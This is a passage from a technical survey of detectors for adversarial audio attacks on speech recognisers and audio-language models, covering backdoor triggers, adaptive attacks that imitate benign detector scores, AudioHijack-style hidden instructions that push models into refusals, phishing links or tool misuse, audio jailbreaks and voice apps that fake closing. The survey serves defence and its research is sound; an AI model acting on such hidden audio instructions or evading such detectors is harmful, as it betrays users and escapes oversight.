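|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | 50% |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | 50% |
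| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 50% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 84% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 50% |

Evading filtering took the attacker almost no extra effort. Evading quantisation and downsampling took more, but both defences still failed completely. An AUC of 0.11 is far worse than guessing, because the attack had made the hostile clips more consistent than ordinary speech. Their transcripts matched the target both before and after the alteration, while benign transcripts still changed by a few letters.

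Mel inversion remained effective until the perturbation was plainly audible. The background noise of a quiet room is about 31 decibels below a person talking, so a perturbation at −15 decibels is much louder than that background. At the limit of 500, none of the altered copies produced the exact target phrase. Only 34% of the unaltered clips produced it, though the others came close, and the average CER from the target was 0.11 across all clips.

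These figures come from the detector's own designers, and a better attack might need less distortion. In the paper's tests of LPC, the detector caught every clip when the attack used the workaround gradient, even when the perturbation was louder than the speech. An attack using an accurate gradient defeated the detector with a perturbation about one-seventh that size. And audible noise protects a device only if someone hears it and finds it odd.

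Hussain and colleagues also amplified perturbations made for an undefended recogniser. Mel inversion and LPC kept an AUC of 0.99 at every volume, up to a maximum change of 8,000 steps. The evidence therefore favours Mel inversion among the five, and Hussain and colleagues recommend it for consumer devices because it caught more hostile clips than the others at very low false positive rates. These results apply to recognisers that produce transcripts; WaveGuard later failed on audio-language models.

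### Votes and noise on single words

Comparing transcripts by CER suits sentences. When the recogniser only picks one word from a short list, a detector can check whether altering the clip changes the word. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested six alterations: MP3 and AAC compression, the telephone codecs Speex and Opus, a band-pass filter, and a combination that shifts the sound to one side and makes it 1% longer. They used a small network that recognised ten spoken words from the Speech Commands collection, whose one-second clips are too short for the temporal dependency check. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which tries random changes and keeps those that work.

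Speex was the best single alteration, with 93.7% precision and 88.5% recall. The band-pass filter reached 97.3% precision but only 40.6% recall, so its alarms were usually right but it missed most attacks. Since the alterations distort sound in different ways, the team combined their results. Raising an alarm when at least three of the six alterations flagged a clip gave 96.1% precision and 88.1% recall. Lowering the threshold to two, a value set automatically using separate training clips, gave 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall.

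The test contained 900 hostile and 900 benign clips. The two-vote rule falsely flagged about 57 of the benign clips, or roughly 6%. The network classified only 40.4% of these flagged clips correctly, against 92.7% of the other benign clips, so a device that responded to an alarm by asking the user to repeat the word would often be right to do so even when there was no attack.

Noise flooding gives each clip a score instead of a yes-or-no vote. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, added increasingly loud random noise to a clip until the predicted word changed. The noise level at that point is the clip's score. A low score suggests an attack, because predictions for adversarial clips tend to change with less noise. If the prediction for a benign "yes" held until the noise reached 600 steps on the 16-bit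 scale and the prediction for an adversarial clip changed at 150, any threshold between those levels would separate them.

Full-band noise alone gave 89.8% precision and 93.1% recall. Noise confined to 0–2,000 Hz, where much of the speech information lies, did about as well, while noise at 6,000–8,000 Hz lowered precision to 82%. A classifier that combined the scores from full-band noise and four separate bands reached 91.8% precision and 93.5% recall. That means about 72 false alarms on 900 benign clips, or 8%. The method can be slow because every noise level requires another run of the network, and the combined version repeats the process five times.

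The noise-flooding test left out 128 generated clips that had failed to fool the network, whereas the voting test used all 1,800 clips generated for it. The small difference in recall between the two methods is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

Neither method was tested against an attacker who knew about it. The voting results suggest that such an attacker would start by moving the perturbation to lower frequencies. In the adversarial clips that the detector missed, the perturbation lay at lower frequencies than in those it caught, closer to the speech, where an alteration cannot remove it without damaging the words. Rajaratnam and colleagues also warn that attackers have beaten ensembles of weak defences in image recognition. WaveGuard's adaptive tests support this warning, since band-limiting and coarse compression were the easiest alterations to defeat.

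### Neural codecs as the alteration

A neural audio codec, a learned form of compression, is an obvious candidate for $g$. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. Each further codebook encodes the error left by the previous one. A decoder rebuilds the sound from the chosen entries. The result is rough when the codec uses few codebooks, but adding more makes it follow the input closely, including any perturbation.

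Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran attacked speech through three neural codecs before transcription. They measured how well the codecs repaired the transcript rather than how well they helped detect attacks, but the results are relevant to both. The base version of Whisper had a word error rate of 5.3% on clean audiobook speech and 38.5% under an untargeted attack that changed each sample by at most a thousandth of full scale. Mimi reduced the error rate on attacked speech to 8.9%, EnCodec to 10.5% and DAC to 11.1%, while the older codecs MP3 and Opus left it above 19%.

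Such a large change in the transcript after compression is promising for a detector, but transcripts of benign speech must also change little, and older codecs look risky in that respect. On another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 compression raised the error rate under the same attack from 10.1% to 17.5%, so it added more errors than it removed.

The attacker in those tests ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues also let the attacker account for it with the same workaround that had failed against LPC, which treats the codec as if it changed nothing. The neural codecs still looked strong, and Whisper's error rate stayed near 7% with all three, even at a limit five times as high. But the team found that the attack had barely moved towards its goal, because the workaround skips the step that matters, the choice of codebook entry.

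Their stronger attack replaces that choice with a weighted average of all the entries that favours the nearest ones. The average changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient, and the weights concentrate on a single entry as the attack proceeds. This attack raised error rates substantially, particularly with few or moderately many codebooks. A moderate number had seemed the best compromise against the unaware attacker, but that advantage largely disappeared.

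An attack that defeats repair may not defeat detection. Prescott's attacker only had to spoil the transcript of the compressed copy. To evade a WaveGuard-style rule, an attacker must make two transcripts agree, and in a targeted attack both must contain the chosen phrase. That is harder, but these experiments did not measure how much harder it is with a neural codec. The results do mean that builders should distrust any codec-based detector whose only adaptive test used the workaround gradient.

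### Ask a second recogniser

A detector can leave the audio unaltered and compare the protected recogniser's transcript with those of other recognisers. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) built such a detector, MVP-EARS, in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. They borrowed the idea from safety-critical software, where separate teams write programs to the same specification in the hope that they will not share the same bugs. In one example, a speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and a perturbation makes DeepSpeech 0.1.0 output "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's services both transcribe the speaker's words correctly, and even DeepSpeech 0.1.1, the next release of the same program, outputs "I wish you live".

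The detector first converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that two spellings of the same sound count as equal. It then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and a classifier uses the scores to decide whether the clip is adversarial. Zeng's team tested it on 2,400 benign clips and 2,400 adversarial ones, 1,800 from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 600 from a genetic algorithm. With three extra recognisers, the accuracy was 99.88%, or about one false alarm and five misses. With DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the only extra recogniser, it was 99.56%, and because the two versions ran in parallel, the second added less than 0.1 seconds per clip.

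The extra recogniser has to transcribe ordinary speech well, because two recognisers also disagree when one of them makes a mistake. When Zeng and colleagues used a Kaldi model that transcribed benign speech poorly, detection accuracy fell below 80%. Noise can also cause disagreement. To imitate an attack with no target phrase, they added ordinary noise, louder than the speech, to 118 benign clips, and the detector flagged more than 90% of them. They counted this as a success, but it suggests that the detector could raise false alarms on a device in a noisy kitchen.

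In *Adversarial Command Detection Using Parallel Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Sankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a small recogniser that needs little computing power could detect attacks on a voice assistant. They used each of four other recognisers to check a Kaldi model, including Pocketsphinx, which runs on a Raspberry Pi. The AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and Pocketsphinx scored highest. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, Pocketsphinx caught half of the attacks.

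Those results are much weaker than Zeng's, partly because the recognisers were weaker. The main model had a word error rate of almost 40% on the benign commands. The test also used only 20 hostile commands hidden in music and 20 benign ones in a synthetic voice. No false alarms in 20 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Some of the disagreement may also come from the music, which only the hostile clips contained.

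Both designs depend on attacks not transferring from one recogniser to another. In 2018 there was good reason to assume this. Zeng's team tried to build clips that would fool two recognisers and failed, and changing one setting in Kaldi was enough to stop attack clips made for it. The team still prepared for future transferable attacks by simulating them. Because two recognisers fooled by the same attack would produce matching transcripts, they replaced some of the hostile clips' similarity scores with scores from benign clips.

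A detector trained only on real attacks caught 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled one of the three extra recognisers. It caught 30% to 65% of those that fooled two, depending on which two. Training on the simulated attacks raised accuracy to 97.2%, but the false positive rate rose to 3.5%, from 0.04% in the original test. The method relies on disagreement between recognisers, so it cannot detect an attack that fools all of them.

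A detector that compares transcripts from two recognisers will miss an attack that makes both output the same command. ZQ-Attack, a 2024 method that refines a sound against several public recognisers, made speech services from four companies output its commands. Attacks also transfer more easily between similar models. Nafez and colleagues' perturbations, for example, carried over from public models to private adaptations of them. A second recogniser with a different architecture and different training data should therefore help, though nobody can know in advance how different it needs to be.

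Cheng and colleagues propose keeping the checking recogniser secret and retraining it often. Halving its training data cut training time by 22%, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.77. Retraining would hamper an attacker who needs the exact model, but it offers less protection against a sound that already works on models the attacker has never seen. The team also suggests, but did not test, that a second recogniser might catch ultrasonic commands. Neither this nor altering the audio seems likely to work, since such a command reaches every recogniser as ordinary speech.

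### Backdoor triggers can be too stable

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples to a model's training data so that the finished model behaves normally until the audio contains a trigger, such as a tone or a whistle, and then gives the attacker's chosen output. Because the model has learned to respond to the trigger, the trigger need not be fragile, and a rule that flags unstable outputs may miss it.

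*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024) looks for clips whose predictions stay too stable when other audio is mixed in. It mixes each incoming clip with 100 other recordings, one at a time, each 10 decibels quieter than the clip, and records the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. For each mixture it measures the model's uncertainty by computing the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. The clip's score is the average over all the mixtures. With ten possible words, the entropy is 0 if one word has all the probability and about 3.3 if all ten are equally likely. An interfering voice makes benign speech ambiguous, but a trigger keeps the probability concentrated on one answer, so *SpeechGuard* flags clips with low scores.

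The detector missed between 0% and 16.1% of triggered clips on models that recognise ten words or digits, with the false positive rate set to 1%. It missed the most when the trigger was environmental noise on one of the two network designs, and raising the false positive rate to 5% reduced those misses to 6.5%. One trigger that the paper describes as ultrasonic was a 6 kHz pulse, which people can hear, so the result cannot be applied to triggers above 20 kHz.

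Some triggers change the whole recording, for example by giving it the echo of a particular room, and stop working when the acoustics change. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for these fragile triggers as well as sturdy ones. It mixes the clip with other speech, which takes 15 further runs of the model, and checks whether the output stays the same too often. It also makes 11 mild changes, such as added noise, a different echo or a slight change of speed, and checks whether the output changes too easily. Two detectors trained only on benign clips score these patterns, and a weighted average of the scores determines whether the clip is flagged.

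SpeechGuard averaged an AUC of 0.979 across seven kinds of trigger on a model that identifies which of 251 people is speaking. STRIP, the earlier method it adapts, looks only for excess stability and averaged 0.904. STRIP was almost perfect on added tones and environmental sounds but reached only 0.76 on room echo, where SpeechGuard reached 0.957. TeCo, another method from image recognition, had an AUC of 0.048 on room echo. It ranked nearly every pair of clips the wrong way round, so reversing the sign of its measurement would have separated them well.

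Wang's team also tested the detector on models that recognise spoken commands, and its average AUC ranged from 0.915 to 0.975 depending on the network. These models choose from a fixed list, so the detector only has to count how often the answer changes. A full transcript nearly always changes by a letter or two when another voice is mixed in, so a detector for full transcripts would have to measure the size of the change instead, using a distance such as the CER.

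The same test might catch some attacks on unpoisoned models. Liu and colleagues' reusable sound inserts its phrase into the transcript whatever the user says next, much like a backdoor trigger. If the phrase stayed in the transcript as the detector mixed in different voices, that would be suspicious. The SpeechGuard and STEP experiments cover only backdoors, so this use remains untested.

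## Measure the model's uncertainty and attention

Before a recogniser's network outputs a letter, it computes thousands of intermediate values and then a score for every letter it could output. A detector can use these numbers instead of comparing finished transcripts, and some versions need only one run of the network. These detectors need access to the model's internals, so they suit someone who runs a recogniser better than someone who buys transcripts from an online service.

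Most of these detectors look for signs that the model is uncertain. An attacked recording still contains the words the person said, and the perturbation adds just enough to make the target phrase score higher than those words, so the gap between their scores is often small. Attackers who know what the detector measures can hide this, but they usually have to add more noise. An ultrasonic or laser command has no competing speech, so these detectors should miss it.

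### Switch off random neurons

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step so that the network does not learn to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) kept dropout on and transcribed each clip 50 times with DeepSpeech, switching off a different random 10% of neurons each time.

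To measure how much the 50 transcripts differ, the detector picks the medoid, the transcript with the smallest average edit distance to the others, and records how far each transcript is from it. For example, if five runs give "open the door" three times, "open the doors" once and "open a door" once, the medoid is "open the door" and the distances are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. An attacked clip should give larger and more scattered distances. A simple classifier uses four statistics describing the distribution of the distances to determine whether to raise an alarm.

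The team attacked 500 Common Voice recordings with the target "okay google unlock phone and delete files" and kept 30% of the clips for testing. Detection accuracy was 96.5% on the Carlini–Wagner attack and 92% on a version designed to be hard to hear. Accuracy depended heavily on the dropout rate. It was only 76.7% on the Carlini–Wagner attack at a rate of 5%, which DeepSpeech's developers had used in training.

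Jayashankar and colleagues also built an attack that had to produce the target phrase both with and without dropout. Accuracy fell to 88.5%, but the AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.95, so the size of the loss is uncertain. They prepared the attack for 5% dropout, while the detector used 10%. They chose those rates because attacks prepared for more than 5% seldom produced the target phrase, and those prepared for 10% almost never did. This is some evidence of robustness, but a weak optimiser can easily make a defence look strong, as happened with temporal dependency.

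Fifty runs also require a lot of computation. Hussain and colleagues measured 2.54 seconds per clip for DeepSpeech, so 50 runs in sequence would take about two minutes. A device would have to run many of them in parallel to answer a spoken command promptly.

### Measure how the probabilities are spread

A detector can use less computation by running the recogniser once and computing the entropy of its output probabilities at each moment in the audio. SpeechGuard used the same measure to catch backdoor triggers, treating low entropy as the warning sign. For perturbations, the warning sign is high entropy, which means the probability is spread over several outputs. For example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.16, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.30.

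In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) tested entropy-based detection on a small recogniser for spoken digits. They scored each clip by its highest entropy and fitted a bell curve to the scores of 1,000 benign clips. The detector flagged a new clip if its score was improbable under that curve, so it needed no examples of attacks. On 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 other benign clips, the AUC was between 0.978 and 0.990 for four types of network, and between 0.991 and 0.998 with quieter perturbations.

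Three of those network types produced several predictions per clip, by using dropout, sampling different weights or combining five separately trained networks. The variance among these predictions worked much worse than entropy, with AUCs of 0.455 to 0.667 at the louder setting. Entropy worked about as well with the ordinary network, which ran once, as with the more elaborate ones.

This is consistent with the good dropout results, because Jayashankar and colleagues compared finished transcripts rather than probabilities. In a preliminary comparison on DeepSpeech, their method reached 96.5% accuracy, against 90.5% for an entropy-based detector. On the attack designed with dropout in mind, the figures were 88.5% and 88.0%. For many builders, that gain will not justify 49 extra runs.

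Däubener and colleagues tested no attacker who knew about the detector, and recognising ten digits is far easier than recognising open speech. Pizarro and colleagues filled both gaps with DistriBlock, which they tested on the seven full-vocabulary recognisers they had also used for temporal dependency. DistriBlock computes six properties of the probabilities at each time step: the entropy, the median, the largest and smallest values, and two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. One of the last two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

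$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities at successive steps and $i$ runs over the possible outputs. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The team expected benign speech to change gradually and attacked speech to jump, but these two measures worked less well than the others.

The team was surprised that the best single score was the median probability, averaged over the clip. Average entropy did about as well. The median probably works because a recogniser may choose among thousands of possible outputs, nearly all of them wrong at any moment, so the median is the probability of a typical wrong output. It is close to zero when one output has almost all the probability, and it rises when the probability spreads out.

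The table gives the average AUC over the seven recognisers for two versions of the detector. One fits a bell curve to the median score of benign clips. The other is a small neural network that takes all the scores as input and was trained on 80 Carlini–Wagner attacks and 80 benign clips.

| Attack | Median score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| The same, against benign clips with added noise | 0.970 | 0.952 |
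| Targeted, shaped to be hard to hear | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Kenansville, untargeted | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Projected gradient descent, untargeted | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| Genetic algorithm, untargeted | 0.597 | 0.694 |

These AUCs are higher than those for temporal dependency on the same clips, and the extra computation took about 20 milliseconds per clip on a server graphics card. But a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still miss attacks. With thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate at 1% or below, the detector using the median score classified 91.6% of clips correctly, averaged over the targeted attacks and over clean and noisy speech. Half the clips were hostile, so it caught roughly 84% of the attacks.

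Untargeted attacks were much harder to detect at a usable threshold. The team aimed to catch at least half of the attacks with at most 1% false alarms, but often could not do both. At the thresholds they chose, the median score raised a false alarm on 49% of benign clips and the neural network on 15%.

### Attackers can imitate benign scores

Pizarro and colleagues then attacked their own detector. Their adaptive attack minimises

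$$(1-\alpha)\,l + \alpha\,|\bar{s} - s(x)|,$$

where $l$ is the usual attack objective, $s(x)$ is the clip's score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score of benign speech. The second term pulls the score towards the middle of the benign range. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and ran 1,000 further steps on attacks that had already fooled the recogniser.

The attacks still produced their target phrases almost every time, and detection accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was 45% for the median score and 54% for the neural network. A majority vote among nine scores did slightly better, at 60.5%.

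The change made the perturbation louder. It had averaged 31 to 54 decibels below the speech, depending on the recogniser, but afterwards it was only 5 to 18 decibels below. Other settings gave quieter noise, but most of those clips failed to fool the detector.

The team used the noise to build a second check. It removes sound above 7 kHz, applies a denoising program and compares the transcripts from before and after, much as WaveGuard does. The check classified 88% to 97% of clips correctly, depending on which version of DistriBlock the attack had evaded.

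However, the attacker in that test had not prepared for the filter. Filtering was the easiest of WaveGuard's alterations to evade, and Jayashankar and colleagues included a denoiser in the optimisation to make attacks that survived denoising. An attacker facing both of Pizarro's checks would need audio that produces the target phrase, imitates benign scores and survives the filter, which may be hard to make. When Jayashankar's team tried to make one attack robust to both dropout and denoising, the optimisation did not finish in a reasonable time. But neither team tested an attack designed to pass both the filter and DistriBlock.

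### Add noise to the raw scores

A recogniser's network first produces raw scores, or logits, and then converts them into probabilities. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, Park, Ji and Kim (2021) compared the logits of 50 benign and 50 attacked clips in DeepSpeech. The top character's lead over the runner-up clustered around 4 to 6 in attacked clips and was often larger in benign ones, reaching about 10. They guess that the runner-up often belongs to the original words, which an attacked clip must preserve for human listeners.

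The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every logit, decodes the result into text and compares it with the normal transcript. The difference between two such noise values has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, so the noise reverses one logit's lead of 5 over another about 12% of the time, but a lead of 10 only about 1% of the time. This can happen at every time step, so an attacked transcript soon accumulates errors.

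The system runs the network once and repeats only the decoding. It averages the CER over four noisy versions and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 60%. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards.)

Park and colleagues' detector made no errors on 500 Carlini–Wagner attacks, 500 benign clips, and another 500 attacks by a method that needs no access to the recogniser's internals. They also played attacks designed for rooms through a loudspeaker to a phone half a metre away. The detector missed 7 of 500 and raised false alarms on 3 of 500 benign clips played the same way. On the same recordings, temporal dependency missed about 300 of the attacks. A check that filters the audio missed 493, because preparing an attack to survive echo and a poor loudspeaker in effect also prepares it to survive filtering.

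Playing and re-recording the clips in a room still removed much of the gap between benign speech and attacks. The team estimated the probability that noise would change the top character. For benign speech, re-recording raised it from 0.02 to 0.24, while for attacks it was 0.40 to 0.45. The team tested only one small room, and a larger or noisier one could narrow the gap further. Their result for attacks hidden in songs is unusable as printed, because the text describes good detection but gives a miss rate of 98.11%.

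Park and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They predicted that making an attack robust to logit noise would take too much computation, but an attacker who can compute gradients already optimizes through the logits and could directly target a larger logit margin. The adaptive attack on DistriBlock easily matched benign scores, so their prediction needs testing.

### Look for unusual activations

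Each neuron, or node, in the network produces a number called its activation. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) looked for clips that give an unusual number of nodes high activations at once.

Their detector first records activations for several hundred benign clips. For a new clip, it gives each node a p-value, roughly the share of benign clips that activated the node at least as strongly. A p-value of 0.02 means that only about 2% did. The detector then sorts the nodes by p-value and searches for the most suspicious group. If $\alpha_k$ is the largest p-value among the $k$ most unusual nodes, the score for that group is

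$$k\,\ln(1/\alpha_k),$$

and the clip's score is the highest value over all $k$, using only p-values below 0.5.

In a layer of 1,000 nodes, a typical benign clip should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest score is then about 368, which comes from the 368 most unusual nodes. If an attack gives 550 nodes a p-value of 0.3 or less, the score is at least 662. The score can be high even when no single node is extreme, because many mildly unusual nodes contribute to it.

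The choice of layer mattered more than anything else. On DeepSpeech, the best of four layers reached an AUC of 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982 on LibriSpeech. Another layer scored 0.158 and 0.038, so attacked clips usually looked less unusual than benign ones. The same layer was best on both speech collections, but on Google's Lingvo recogniser the best layer reached only 0.755 and the other three stayed between 0.479 and 0.571. The method needs no examples of attacks to score a clip, but a builder would need some to choose the layer.

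Akinwande and colleagues discussed an adaptive attack but didn't run one. They argued that the attacker would have to make the activations look normal in every layer and for every possible group of nodes, which would take an enormous amount of time. But their detector reads one layer at a time, so an attacker who knew which layer it used would only need to make the activations in that layer look normal.

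### Hidden instructions in audio-language models

The detectors above protect systems that transcribe speech, whereas audio-language models answer questions about a recording, hold conversations and sometimes call tools. The 79% to 96% success rates that Piacente reported for hidden instructions come from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the attack AudioHijack.

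In their scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording and asks about it, in speech or writing. An attacker has altered the recording beforehand without knowing what the user will ask. The team tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: saying there is no audio, refusing the request, giving false information, passing on a phishing link, adopting a different persona and misusing tools. Recordings prepared on public models also worked on commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral AI, where tool misuse succeeded in 41% to 65% of attempts.

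Chen and colleagues then tried several ways to detect the altered recordings.

| What the detector examines | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own review of its answer | 28% of attacks caught, 4% false alarms |
| Change in the logits when part of the audio is masked | AUC 0.71–0.85 |
| Change in the logits after WaveGuard's alterations | AUC below 0.6 |
| Attention to the recording and to the user's request | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |
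| The same, against an attacker who knows about it | Precision 0.90, recall 0.69 |

In the first method, self-reflection, the model checks whether its own answer is consistent with the user's request. This caught openly malicious answers more often than the other misbehaviours, but it missed almost every case in which the model refused or said it could not hear the recording, because those are plausible answers to an ordinary request. Warning the model in advance, with examples of attacks in its prompt, also had little effect. For four of the six misbehaviours, the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points.

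### Why comparing characters stops working

WaveGuard's character comparison makes sense when the only correct text is what the person said. But a model that answers open-ended questions can word a correct answer in many ways. Asked what a recording is about, it might answer "The speaker describes a trip to Lisbon" the first time and "Someone talks about their holiday in Portugal" the second. Both are right, but the CER between them is high. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so even the same recording and question can produce different answers.

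A hijacked answer might even be more stable than a normal one. If the attack produces a response such as "I cannot hear anything," the wording may barely change when the detector alters the audio. A rule that flags large changes would then accept the hijacked answer and flag the normal one.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared the logits instead of the words. One test masks some of the audio tokens, the units in which the model receives sound, and adds the KL divergences in both directions between the outputs with and without masking. It worked best when it masked only a small part of the audio. Even so, when the threshold was set so that the miss rate and false positive rate were equal, both were between 21% and 36%. According to the team, the altered recording makes the model assign such high probabilities to its answer that masking has little effect. In contrast, attacks on speech recognisers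 can be detected because the recogniser's first choice scores only slightly higher than its second.

The adapted WaveGuard test used the same measure after quantisation, resampling, filtering or LPC, and none of the four reached an AUC of 0.6. AudioHijack's perturbation resembles natural room echo, which these alterations probably don't remove, and the logits may also shift when the detector alters benign audio. The team did not test Mel inversion, WaveGuard's strongest alteration against adaptive attackers, so the result doesn't rule out every detector that alters the audio.

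### What the attention measure computes

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, components called attention heads assign a weight to every earlier position in the input and the answer. Each head's weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights.

Chen and colleagues measured how much weight the answer's tokens gave to the recording and how much they gave to the user's request, and subtracted one from the other:

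$$D_{attn} = W_{data} - W_{ctx}.$$

Suppose an attention head normally gives a weight of 0.4 to the recording and 0.3 to the request, a difference of 0.1. If it gives 0.8 to an altered recording and 0.05 to the request, the difference is 0.75. The detector collects these differences across the model's heads and layers and compresses them into a few numbers that capture most of the variation. A linear classifier then uses those numbers to separate benign recordings from altered ones.

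The paper gives no false positive rate for this classifier. If the test used equal numbers of benign and altered recordings, the precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.93 imply a rate of about 2%.

To evade the detector, the attacker made the recording draw less attention. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points, while the detector's recall fell from 0.93 to 0.69. Precision fell to 0.90, which implies a false positive rate of about 8% if there were equal numbers of adversarial and benign clips. But an attacker cannot change how benign recordings score, so the team may have retrained the classifier on the new attack. If so, a detector already in use and not trained on that attack might catch fewer than 69% of adversarial clips.

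The measure also depends on knowing which part of the input is the recording and which is the request. They are easy to tell apart when a user uploads a file and types a question, but less so when one microphone picks up everything. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) considers the harder case, where injected audio plays while the user is talking. It assumes the defender has no stored voiceprints, because many voice agents serve temporary or multiple users and imitated voices can fool speaker recognition. The defence must suppress the injected speech without damaging the user's own, and it may ask the user to confirm a request.

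### Newer detectors look for harmful requests

Several detectors from 2026 protect audio-language models from jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model answer a request it should refuse. AudioHijack is a different problem because the user is the victim and the hidden instruction may be to do something that looks harmless, such as sending an email.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper that screens audio before it reaches the model. Across ten models and five kinds of jailbreak, VoiceShield cut the average jailbreak success rate from 28.0% to 19.0%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks that stated the harmful instruction openly from 17.6% to 0.4%. When the attacker instead tried many accents, emotions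 and speaking styles until one worked, the success rate fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable in the middle layers of six models, even when the model went on to give an unsafe answer. Their detector converts the internal values at the last position of the prompt into a risk score between 0 and 1. A high score activates small add-on modules in later layers that make the model refuse.

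Unsafe answers fell from an average of 17.9% to 0.4% when the training data included examples from the same benchmark, and to 2.6% when it did not. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points in the first case. Some results were worse than the 2.6% average. For example, on one benchmark left out of training, the unsafe rate for the model Voxtral Small fell only from 22.8% to 13.2%.

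The risk score reduces unnecessary refusals. On Qwen2-Audio, the full system raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.3 points, while a version that kept the add-on modules active all the time raised them by 21.9. Liao and colleagues did not test the system against attackers who knew about the detector or against hidden instructions of the AudioHijack kind. A score that measures harmful intent could easily miss an instruction to open a web page.

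A detector that uses a model's internal values may also perform well without needing them. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers to detect perturbations that jailbreak an audio-language model, one on the model's internal values and the other directly on the input. The two did equally well. The internal classifier had learned to recognise that family of perturbations, whether or not the jailbreak succeeded. Flagging a failed attack does no harm, but a detector that has learned one family of perturbations may miss others. The AudioHijack tests did not compare the attention measure with a classifier trained on the sound alone, so it is unclear how much of the measure's accuracy requires access to the model's attention.

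## Check an exchange against the conversation so far

A context-sensitive detector checks whether an utterance or reply fits the conversation around it. This makes it useful against malicious voice apps, which leave no trace in the sound. *Dangerous Skills*, posted in 2018 and published in 2019, describes one that Zhang, Mi and colleagues built for Alexa and Google Assistant. It analyzes only the text of an exchange, not the waveform, so a hidden command that fits the conversation can go undetected.

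### How an app pretends to leave

In voice masquerading, a running app pretends to hand over to another app, or to close, while it keeps listening. The attack worked because both assistants at the time ran only one app at once and sent it nearly everything the user said, including requests meant for the assistant. On Alexa, even "stop" and "cancel" went to the app, which then had to close itself. Only "exit" made Alexa force the app to close. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 91% of Alexa users said they used "stop" to leave an app and 14% said they used "exit".

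Of the 156 Echo and Google Home owners in the survey, about a quarter had tried to open one app while talking to another, and about half had tried to change the volume. To tell whether an app had closed, 78% relied mainly on a phrase such as "Goodbye" or on silence, rather than on the device's light. A malicious app can imitate both signals by saying "Goodbye" without ending the session, then playing a silent recording while the device waits for more speech. This kept a session open for 192 seconds on Alexa and 384 seconds on Google Assistant, and longer if the device picked up any talk.

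Faking a switch to another app was also easy. When Google Assistant opened a new app, it said "Sure, here is" and the app's name, then played a short sound. It spoke in a different accent from the one apps used. The team recorded an announcement and played it from their own app, and the participants in their study did not notice. Checking apps before publication cannot rule this out, because an app runs on its developer's server, where the developer can change it after approval.

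### Check what the app says

One part of the detector, the skill response checker, looks for replies that resemble the assistant's own messages. It holds a list of these messages, and a neural network turns each message and each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. If the two vectors are $u$ and $v$, their similarity is

$$SR = \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. A reply is suspicious if its highest similarity to any message on the list exceeds 0.8. The checker raises the alarm once the user speaks again, before the app can receive the answer.

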